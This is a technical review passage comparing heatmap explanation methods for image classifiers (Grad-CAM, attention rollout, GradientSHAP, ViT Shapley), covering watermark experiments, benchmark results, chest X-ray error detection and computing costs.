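Planted evidence usually stands out. The shapes in CLEVR-XAI lie on a bare surface, and the cartoon birds have brightly coloured parts. A heatmap might mark these shapes and parts because the network used them, or because they have strong edges and bright colours. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two explanations.

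They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and trained the same kind of convolutional network in three ways:

- with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so that the watermark was a clue to the class
- with the watermark on half of the dogs and half of the cats, so that it gave no information
- with no watermarks

The first group of networks learned to use the watermark. On similar photographs, they gave a random dog a higher dog score than a random cat with probability 0.92, but this fell to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer informative. For the second group, the probability was about 0.89 in both cases.

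Clark and colleagues then computed heatmaps for the same test photographs with and without the watermark, using GradientSHAP and four other methods. They divided the average heat in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was close to 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, regardless of how the network was trained. Among the networks trained with watermarks, the presence of a watermark in the test photograph accounted for 68% of the variation in GradientSHAP's ratio, while whether the watermark had been a clue in training accounted for 2%. The other methods gave similar figures. A simple edge detector that doesn't use the network also highlighted the watermark.

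A second experiment gave similar results. Clark and colleagues changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. GradientSHAP gave more heat to the lightness values of brighter photographs, whether or not brightness had been a clue in training.

So heat on a watermark is poor evidence that the network learned it as a clue. Clark and colleagues go further and say that the heatmaps are largely independent of the model. Their main comparison doesn't establish that, because a watermark can affect the output without being informative. Networks that had never seen a watermark scored 0.90 on clean photographs and 0.87 when half of the photographs had one. The watermarks affected their output, so some of the heat on the watermarks may have been faithful.

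Another result is harder to explain away. They reversed the colour code, so that 0 meant bright and 1 meant dark, and trained new networks, which were about as accurate as before. GradientSHAP now gave the watermarked area less heat than the same area without a watermark. GradientSHAP multiplies gradients by each pixel's difference from a baseline. With a baseline of zero, pixels with small values get little heat, so the heatmap depends heavily on an arbitrary choice of colour code.

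The study covers one type of convolutional network and doesn't include Grad-CAM, rollout or Shapley methods that remove regions. It also doesn't overturn the case of the horse photographs, where two models produced different heatmaps for the same picture. Salience alone can't explain that difference, and Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it by editing the mark. Clark and colleagues are right that synthetic tests should make the planted evidence no more conspicuous than its surroundings. CLEVR-XAI partly meets this condition, because every shape stands out but the question concerns only one.

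### A pixel that only removes noise

Clark and colleagues also question what the right answer should be when a model uses a suppressor variable, an input that has no relation to the class on its own but helps the model remove noise from another input.

Suppose pixel 1 lies on an animal and pixel 2 on the wall beside it. The animal adds 1 to the brightness of pixel 1 if it is a dog and 0 if it is a cat. A lamp, which is on in half of the photographs of each animal, adds 1 to both pixels. The classifier subtracts the lamp's effect:

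dog score = pixel 1 − pixel 2

The table gives the Shapley values when content from random photographs replaces an absent pixel. The two values add up to the score minus the average score, which is ½.

| Photograph | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Dog score | Value of pixel 1 | Value of pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, lamp off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Dog, lamp on | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −½ |
| Cat, lamp off | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | ½ |
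| Cat, lamp on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −½ |

The score is always right, but only because the classifier uses the wall. On its own, a brightness of 1 in pixel 1 could mean a dog with the lamp off or a cat with the lamp on. For the dog with the lamp off, the wall gets all the credit, even though it looks the same beside dogs and cats. Filling absent pixels with plausible values still gives this suppressor credit, with each pixel getting ¼ in the same photograph.

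Clark and colleagues argue that a heatmap shouldn't mark pixel 2. They follow earlier work that counts a feature as important only if it is statistically linked to the class. A person who sees the wall highlighted may conclude that the classifier relies on a misleading clue and stop it from using the wall, which would make its predictions worse. A scientist looking for signs of a disease could waste effort on a feature unrelated to it. They add that removal tests encourage the error of marking suppressors, because removing a suppressor harms the model's predictions.

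Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead define the right answer as the features that influence the prediction, whether or not the model has learned a true relationship. By that definition, a correct heatmap must mark pixel 2, since changing it changes the score as much as changing pixel 1 does.

The second view fits the meaning of faithfulness better, because a heatmap that left out the wall would misrepresent the calculation. The danger that Clark and colleagues describe comes from assuming that whatever the classifier used is evidence of a dog. Checking that assumption requires looking at the photographs as well as the heatmap. If the wall is equally bright beside dogs and cats, it isn't a clue to the class by itself, and the classifier must be using it together with something else.

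### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test in 2018 that doesn't require a known answer. As Arras and colleagues describe it, the test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and compares the heatmaps before and after. A second version retrains the network on the same images with shuffled labels. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed.

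Arras and colleagues found almost the reverse order in CLEVR-XAI, where Guided Backpropagation put 58% of its heat on the object the question asked about and Grad-CAM put 9% there. They suspect that the randomisation test is too far from the actual task, because it judges a method partly by its behaviour on a network that nobody would use. Guided Backpropagation put 72% of its heat on objects of any kind, so about four fifths of the heat on objects was on the one in the question. An edge detector couldn't single out that object, because it has no access to the question.

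The two results are compatible because one test measures whether a heatmap changes with the weights and the other measures where the heat falls. Arras and colleagues also discuss later findings that Guided Backpropagation and some forms of relevance propagation become nearly independent of a network's later layers. They saw no sign of harm in their own 12-layer network, but accept that the problem may be serious in much deeper ones.

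Randomising the weights in the attention layers would change an attention rollout heatmap. If we randomise only the final layer, which turns the class token into class scores, the scores become meaningless but the heatmap stays exactly the same. Exact Shapley values depend only on the outputs, so they generally change whenever the outputs do.

A heatmap can pass the weight-randomization test and still be wrong. If we flip a perfectly faithful heatmap from left to right, it changes with the weights exactly as much as the original does, so it passes, but it marks the wrong side of the photograph. The test can also miss the error Grad-CAM made in Rao and colleagues' grids. When Grad-CAM explained the score for a butterfly at the top left, it also marked one at the bottom right, which had no connection to the score. It did so because the same feature maps responded to both butterflies. Random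 weights would change those feature maps and the heat on both butterflies, so Grad-CAM could pass despite the error.

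## What direct comparisons and user studies have found

Direct comparisons test several heatmap methods on the same images. Recent ones reach different conclusions about whether Grad-CAM or attention rollout works better on vision transformers, mainly because they measure different things. Other studies examine whether heatmaps help people notice a classifier's mistakes.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

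In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods on eight networks, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The networks were ResNet-50, the standard transformer ViT-B/16 and six newer designs without a class token. Rollout needs that token, so it ran only on ViT-B/16. The benchmark included GradientSHAP but not sampled Shapley values, so it gives only indirect evidence about Shapley attribution.

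The table gives results for ViT-B/16. In this version of the pointing game, a heatmap scored a hit if its brightest pixel fell inside a rectangle around the object. Instability measures how much the heatmap changes when the photograph changes slightly. Concentration is 0 when the heat is spread evenly and approaches 1 when it falls on very few pixels.

| Method | Pointing game | Instability | Concentration |
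|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 1.94 | 0.71 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.70 | 1.42 | 0.66 |
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Random pixel | 0.61 | – | – |

The rectangles covered 59% of the photograph on average, which is why a random pixel did so well. Rollout was barely better than chance. GradientSHAP may have scored lower because Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every heatmap before scoring it, so the brightest pixel could be one with strong evidence against the class.

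Scoring with rectangles also overstated how well Grad-CAM located objects. By that measure, it scored a perfect 1.00 on three of the newer networks, Swin-B, MaxViT-S and MobileViT. Nishankar and colleagues then measured the share of heat inside the object's exact outline, which enclosed 18% of the photograph on average. Grad-CAM's shares on those three networks were 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55, so 40% to 49% of its heat lay off the object. The 0.60 was the best result of any method on any network. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradients vary when noise is added to the photograph, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. This stricter test covered only six methods, which did not include rollout or GradientSHAP.

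Grad-CAM did worst on EfficientViT, a design with linear attention. Its pointing score was 0.70 on the smaller version and 0.55 on the larger one, where only 27% of its heat fell inside the outline. GradientSHAP scored 0.86 and 0.84 on these networks, so the order of the two methods reversed. Nishankar and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's failure to linear attention, which lets every location draw on the whole image. In a check on 20 photographs, the strength of EfficientViT's final features varied about half as much across the image as Swin's did. The explanation is plausible, but EfficientViT was the only design in the benchmark with linear attention, so something else about it could be responsible.

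A method's rank on one network poorly predicted its rank on another. The average correlation between two networks' pointing-game rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT.

Rollout was by far the most stable method on ViT-B/16, but its heatmaps were also nearly flat. Stability alone is weak evidence for a method, because a heatmap that ignored the photograph would be perfectly stable. The stability scores also depend on the implementation. When Nishankar and colleagues ran a second implementation of Grad-CAM on 100 photographs, its instability on ViT-B/16 was 0.27 instead of 1.94.

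Grad-CAM++ performed poorly on ViT-B/16. Its pointing score of 0.49 was below chance, and its average instability was 17.2, with a value of 523 for one photograph in the second run. Nishankar and colleagues trace this to division by numbers close to zero in the coefficient β, whose denominator is 2 + *g*ₖ(*p*) × Σ *A*ₖ. In most convolutional networks the responses are never negative, so the denominator is at least 2 wherever the gradient is positive. A transformer's tokens contain negative numbers, so the denominator can approach zero, and a tiny change in the photograph can then change the weight enormously.

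### A faithfulness score that measured noise

Nishankar and colleagues also computed the faithfulness correlation, which compares the heat in random sets of pixels with the effect of replacing them. Every average lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test of 11 methods found no significant difference between them (*p* = 0.57). The test excluded rollout and AttnLRP because neither runs on every network.

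The settings probably explain the result. Each set contained 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the photograph, so replacing it hardly affected the classifier. Each photograph also had only 20 sets. Correlations between two unrelated lists of 20 numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.23. The scores for individual photographs varied about as much, with a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25, so the test measured little besides chance. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings. They used a popular software library's default set size, but cut the number of sets from the default of 100 to save computing time.

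### Rollout and Grad-CAM on silicon wafers

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (May 2026), Jia, Zhao and Li reached nearly the opposite conclusion about rollout. They trained four networks to sort maps of silicon wafers into nine classes, such as a ring of defects at the edge or a cluster in the centre. Each map is 64 by 64 pixels and shows which chips are defective.

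Jia and colleagues used rollout for ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, and Grad-CAM for the other three networks. They measured deletion scores (lower is better) by setting pixels to zero, which is also the value for the empty area around a wafer. Averaged over three training runs, rollout scored 0.211. Grad-CAM scored 0.432 on Swin-Tiny, 0.495 on ResNet-18 and 0.525 on DenseNet-121. The next table covers one training run per network, for which they also tried a random deletion order and a different fill.

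| Network and heatmap | Set to zero | Set to zero, random order | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.700 |
| ResNet-18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.681 |

Deletion scores from different networks aren't automatically comparable, because one network may be less affected by missing pixels than another. Here the random-order scores are similar, so most of rollout's lead must come from the heatmaps. RISE, which masks random parts of the image, scored between 0.091 and 0.130 on all four networks. This also suggests that the networks were about equally easy to explain.

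ViT-Tiny was the least accurate of the four classifiers, and a weaker classifier might rely on fewer pixels and so be easier to disrupt. Jia and colleagues checked this on 140 wafers that all four networks classified correctly. The order stayed the same, with 0.216 for rollout and 0.452 to 0.554 for Grad-CAM.

On the two convolutional networks, Grad-CAM was no better than a random order. For ResNet-18, it put almost the same blob in the upper left of every wafer. Low resolution was probably part of the problem. For such small images, Swin-Tiny's last feature maps have only 2 × 2 locations, too few to single out a small cluster of defects, while ViT-Tiny has 16 × 16 patches.

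To separate the effect of the method from that of the network, Jia and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to ViT-Tiny. It scored 0.492, close to the 0.480 for a random order. They conclude that rollout's advantage comes from reading the attention weights directly. But they took Grad-CAM from the last transformer layer, and their example heatmap is blank. If they used that layer's output, every patch had a gradient of exactly zero, so all the pixels were tied and the test measured the order in which the software broke ties. The paper describes checking for non-zero gradients in the two convolutional networks but mentions no such check for ViT-Tiny.

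This doubt doesn't apply to a comparison between two attention heatmaps. In ViT-Tiny, the last layer's attention alone had a deletion score of 0.367, where lower is better, and full rollout had a score of 0.211, so combining the layers clearly helped in this network.

Rollout's lead disappeared when Jia and colleagues blurred the highest-ranked pixels instead of setting them to zero. Grad-CAM on ResNet-18 then had the best score, and ViT-Tiny with rollout came third, just ahead of Swin-Tiny. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a compact cluster of defects leaves enough of it for the classifier to recognise, so marking the cluster precisely does little to improve a heatmap's score. They give no random-order scores for blurring, so their results don't show which of these heatmaps were better than chance.

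The ranking also changed with the images. On photographs of factory products, with networks pretrained on ImageNet, rollout was the worst at finding the pixels that changed the output. It scored 0.770 on ViT-Tiny, while Grad-CAM scored 0.413 on ResNet-18, 0.509 on Swin-Tiny and 0.671 on DenseNet-121 (lower is better). But rollout overlapped best with the outlines of the defects, at 0.244 compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for Grad-CAM. This second experiment used 200 images and one training run per network.

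### ViT Shapley against the older methods

In 2022, Covert and colleagues compared their trained explainer, ViT Shapley, with Grad-CAM and rollout on the same vision transformers. They used ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays. They removed patches by masking attention in a classifier they had fine-tuned on incomplete images.

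| Method | ImageNette insertion | ImageNette deletion | MURA insertion | MURA deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.899 | 0.681 |
| Attention rollout | 0.938 | 0.880 | 0.845 | 0.692 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.962 | 0.793 | 0.890 | 0.592 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 |
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 |

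ViT Shapley did best on all four scores. The ImageNette deletion scores are high for every method because this classifier can recognise one of ten classes from very few patches. On 100 of the photographs, KernelSHAP run until its estimates converged did even better than ViT Shapley, with a deletion score of 0.589. Shapley heatmaps therefore improved on this test as the estimates became more accurate.

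The comparison favours ViT Shapley, because the classifier that scored the heatmaps also produced the outputs used to train its explainer. Covert and colleagues repeated the scoring with a separately trained classifier, and ViT Shapley kept its lead. When they retrained a classifier on the masked photographs, several other methods did better than ViT Shapley at deletion. They attribute this to the shape and position of the deleted area, which can reveal the class. When they retrained without giving the network the patches' positions, ViT Shapley again caused the fastest fall in accuracy for small numbers of deleted patches.

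ViT Shapley's advantage was larger for classes other than the correct one. For these classes, a good heatmap finds the patches that increase the classifier's output for, say, "parachute" in a photograph of something else. Restoring the top patches first gave an average insertion score of 0.093 with ViT Shapley, 0.023 with RISE, 0.021 with Grad-CAM and 0.005 with a random order. Rollout can't be tested this way because it produces the same heatmap for every class.

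Covert and colleagues also computed a faithfulness correlation, and their values were far from zero. On ImageNette, rollout scored 0.704, ViT Shapley 0.711 and SmoothGrad, a gradient method, 0.703, even though SmoothGrad's deletion score was hardly better than random. The correlations were probably high because the sets of patches in this test ranged from very small to very large. Even a heatmap that gave every patch the same positive value, and so contained no information, would score high. The total heat in a set would depend only on the set's size, and removing more patches usually lowers the probability more. Like Nishankar and colleagues' version, this test fails to separate the methods, but for the opposite reason.

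### Why the comparisons disagree

The pointing game uses only the brightest pixel, while a deletion test uses the whole ranking. If rollout's brightest spot falls on an empty patch that collects attention, rollout loses the pointing game for that photograph. A deletion test removes that patch in the first step, and the score then depends on the rest of the ranking. On the wafers, rollout had recurring bright spots near the edge, where the wafer meets the background, but still got a low deletion score.

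Grad-CAM shows the reverse pattern. It found the object's rectangle in 93% of Nishankar and colleagues' photographs, but its deletion score on ImageNette was only slightly better than random. Covert and colleagues, like Nishankar and colleagues, computed it from the normalised tokens just before the last attention step, where the gradients aren't zero. So a blank heatmap may explain why Grad-CAM failed on the wafer transformer, but Grad-CAM can do badly at deletion even when its gradients are usable. The pointing game requires only one bright peak on the object. Deletion is harder when the network can recognise a class from a few patches, because the class's probability won't fall unless the heatmap ranks nearly all of the informative patches correctly.

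The transformer's size also matters. Covert and colleagues repeated their ImageNette test with four sizes, and the table gives the deletion scores.

| Transformer | Random order | Rollout | Grad-CAM | ViT Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 0.907 | 0.698 | 0.809 | 0.457 |
| ViT-Small | 0.934 | 0.814 | 0.898 | 0.591 |
| ViT-Base | 0.951 | 0.880 | 0.937 | 0.691 |
| ViT-Large | 0.956 | 0.928 | 0.924 | 0.742 |

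Rollout beat a random order by 0.209 on ViT-Tiny but by only 0.028 on ViT-Large. ViT Shapley's lead over random fell by only about half, from 0.450 to 0.214, so greater tolerance of missing patches can't explain all of rollout's decline. The wafer study used a ViT-Tiny with three heads per layer, and Nishankar and colleagues used ViT-B/16, which has 12. Averaging a few heads may hide less than averaging many, though nobody has tested this explanation here. Rollout's good result on wafers is therefore weak evidence about larger transformers.

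Other differences come from the images and from the value used to fill removed regions. Most of the ImageNet photographs have one large object near the middle, and a smooth heatmap with a central peak does well on them. A wafer map may contain only a thin scratch or a small cluster. Setting a chip to zero removes it cleanly from the map, but blacking out a square of a photograph adds new edges. None of these studies supports a general ranking of the three methods, and Jia and colleagues conclude the same about their own results.

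### Chest X-rays at three hospitals

Researchers often recommend heatmaps in medicine so that doctors can notice when a classifier has relied on the wrong part of an image. *AutoSIGHT* (2025) reports that an earlier benchmark of seven heatmap methods on chest X-rays found that Grad-CAM located diseases best, but all seven did poorly compared with human experts.

Many papers since then have judged their heatmaps by eye. *GastroViT* (2025), which classifies images of the digestive tract, compares Grad-CAM and SHAP heatmaps side by side and concludes that they highlight the same area. It argues that such heatmaps help physicians by increasing their trust in the classifier. But agreement between two methods on selected images doesn't show that either method shows what the classifier used, and more trust is useful only when the classifier is right.

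In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether heatmaps can separate a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. They trained DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16 on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested both networks on 25,554 X-rays from that hospital, a second American hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. The networks looked for up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. Between 47% and 66% of the findings they reported were wrong.

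Chapagai and colleagues began with the pointing game, using 520 findings that radiologists had also located. Grad-CAM's brightest pixel fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of the findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with ViT-B/16. The radiologists' own points did so for 88.8%. Grad-CAM's results varied widely by disease. With DenseNet-121, its brightest pixel fell inside the outline in 96.4% of enlarged-heart cases on X-rays from the first hospital, but in only 5.3% of cases of thickening of the lung's lining in Hanoi.

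Next, they scored every heatmap by how strongly its heat concentrated on the chest. The score is the share of heat inside the chest divided by the share of the image the chest covers, so evenly spread heat scores 1. If wrong answers tend to come with heat in irrelevant places, their heatmaps should score lower than those for correct answers.

Heatmap scores usually didn't distinguish correct reports from wrong ones. In random pairs of one correct and one wrong report from the first hospital, the correct one had the higher Grad-CAM score 48.4% of the time for DenseNet-121 and 52.4% for ViT-B/16, where guessing would give 50%. The correct report had the higher network confidence 64.6% and 66.0% of the time, respectively. LIME and SHAP heatmaps, which the researchers computed for up to 500 X-rays per site, were no better at this hospital, scoring 49.6% and 45.4% for DenseNet-121.

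In Hanoi, DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM score became somewhat informative, at 61.8%, though confidence was still better, at 68.5%. Much of this difference came from the mix of diseases; within single diseases, the typical figure was 53%.

Chapagai and colleagues also built an error detector, tuned at the first hospital, from the network's confidence and the consistency of its answers across slightly altered copies of the X-ray. Adding the heatmap score left the detector's accuracy almost unchanged, and they could rule out an improvement of more than 1.1 percentage points for either network at any site. For DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, adding the score made the detector 2.3 points worse. The detector counted heat on the chest as a sign of error because it was associated with slightly more errors at the first hospital, but in Hanoi it was associated with fewer.

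In the Hanoi results for DenseNet-121, 56.6% of the reported findings were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half of the findings lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most heat on the chest lowered it to 50.3%.

The mathematics of Grad-CAM partly explains this result for DenseNet-121. The network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, so before clipping, the heatmap is an exact rearrangement of the class score. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that the heatmap isn't independent evidence about the decision. The location of the heat could still have added information beyond the score, but in these tests it added almost none. The Grad-CAM heatmaps had also passed the weight-randomisation test, so a heatmap can depend on what a network has learned without helping to find its errors.

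The methods also often disagreed. For ViT-B/16, chest scores from Grad-CAM correlated at only 0.08 to 0.22 with those from LIME and SHAP, while LIME and SHAP scores correlated at 0.51 to 0.62. For DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed much better, at 0.66 to 0.79. The visual agreement in *GastroViT* may therefore not carry over to other networks.

### Whether heatmaps help people

Chapagai and colleagues reduced each heatmap to one number. A radiologist looking at the whole heatmap might notice more, such as heat on a pacemaker, which would raise the score because the pacemaker lies within the chest. The results therefore don't prove that heatmaps are useless to doctors. But Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study in which showing clinicians explanations did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model. That study is more direct evidence than a localisation score because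 it tested people on the task that heatmaps are supposed to help with.

Many user studies give participants an easier task. In the original Grad-CAM tests, online workers chose which of two objects a heatmap depicted. A person can do this well without learning anything about when the classifier fails. Preferences are an even weaker guide. In Draelos and Carin's study, online workers judged Grad-CAM to be more focused on the object than HiResCAM, even where Grad-CAM misrepresented the network.

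*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) tested a new Shapley-based method in a user study. The method divides an image into connected light and dark shapes and uses KernelSHAP to estimate a Shapley value for each. It also describes the shapes in words, so an explanation can read "a large elongated structure" rather than only showing a coloured patch. Prabhakaran and colleagues report that participants found the explanations easy to use and preferred them to those from the standard methods.

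An explanation can be easy to use and still mark the wrong pixels. In MorphoSHAP, a small shape can lie inside a larger one, and showing the larger shape also reveals the smaller. Suppose a classifier uses only a bird's eye, and the eye lies inside a shape that covers the head. Showing either shape reveals the eye, so each gets a Shapley value of ½. Each pixel in the heatmap gets the sum of the values of the shapes that contain it. The eye therefore gets 1, and the rest of the head gets ½ although the classifier ignores it. A viewer may well like this heatmap, because the head seems a sensible place for a bird classifier to look.

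*AI-Generated Images* (2026) studies how people interpret 16 explanation techniques for classifiers that detect computer-generated pictures, and compares the heatmaps with the areas that people expect to matter. This comparison measures plausibility, which could differ especially sharply from faithfulness here because a detector may rely on faint traces that people don't notice. A faithful heatmap could therefore look wrong to almost everyone.

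A more demanding study would ask people to predict the classifier's answers to new images, or to spot its mistakes, with and without a heatmap. It would also need to include images the classifier gets wrong. If participants accept wrong answers more readily after seeing a heatmap, the heatmap has done harm, even if they say it helped them understand.

### Computing cost

Grad-CAM, rollout and GradientSHAP all take a fraction of a second. Shapley attribution takes from milliseconds to hours, depending on the estimator. The table gives times per heatmap on a graphics card. Nishankar and colleagues' figures are averages over the networks each method applies to, and Covert and colleagues' are for ViT-Base on ImageNette.

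| Method | Nishankar and colleagues | Covert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 27 ms | 28 ms |
| GradientSHAP | 33 ms | – |
| Attention rollout | 41 ms | 11 ms |
| ViT Shapley, after training | – | 10 ms |
| RISE | 0.67 s | 8.2 s |
| LIME | 1.5 s | – |
| KernelSHAP, until converged | – | 30 minutes to 2 hours |

Grad-CAM needs a separate backward pass for each class. Covert and colleagues measured 276 milliseconds for all ten ImageNette classes, or about 28 milliseconds per class, and 986 milliseconds for 37 pet breeds. ViT Shapley produces the heatmaps for every class in a single run. Rollout also needs only one run, but it produces only one heatmap.

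At these speeds, explaining 50,000 photographs would take about 22 minutes with Grad-CAM and nearly three years with converged KernelSHAP, using the lower figure of 30 minutes per photograph. A trained explainer would take less than ten minutes, after 19 hours of training.

Slower methods don't reliably produce better heatmaps. In Nishankar and colleagues' pointing game, RISE, LIME and a method that slides a grey square over the photograph (11 seconds per heatmap) were no better on the whole than much faster gradient methods. On the wafers, RISE needed 4,000 runs per image but brought a large improvement in the deletion score. On the photographs of factory products, it did worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks where Jia and colleagues compared them. They recommend using a slow method such as RISE to check a fast one before relying on it. Their second experiment suggests that RISE is worth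 checking too, against a random order of pixels on the same images.
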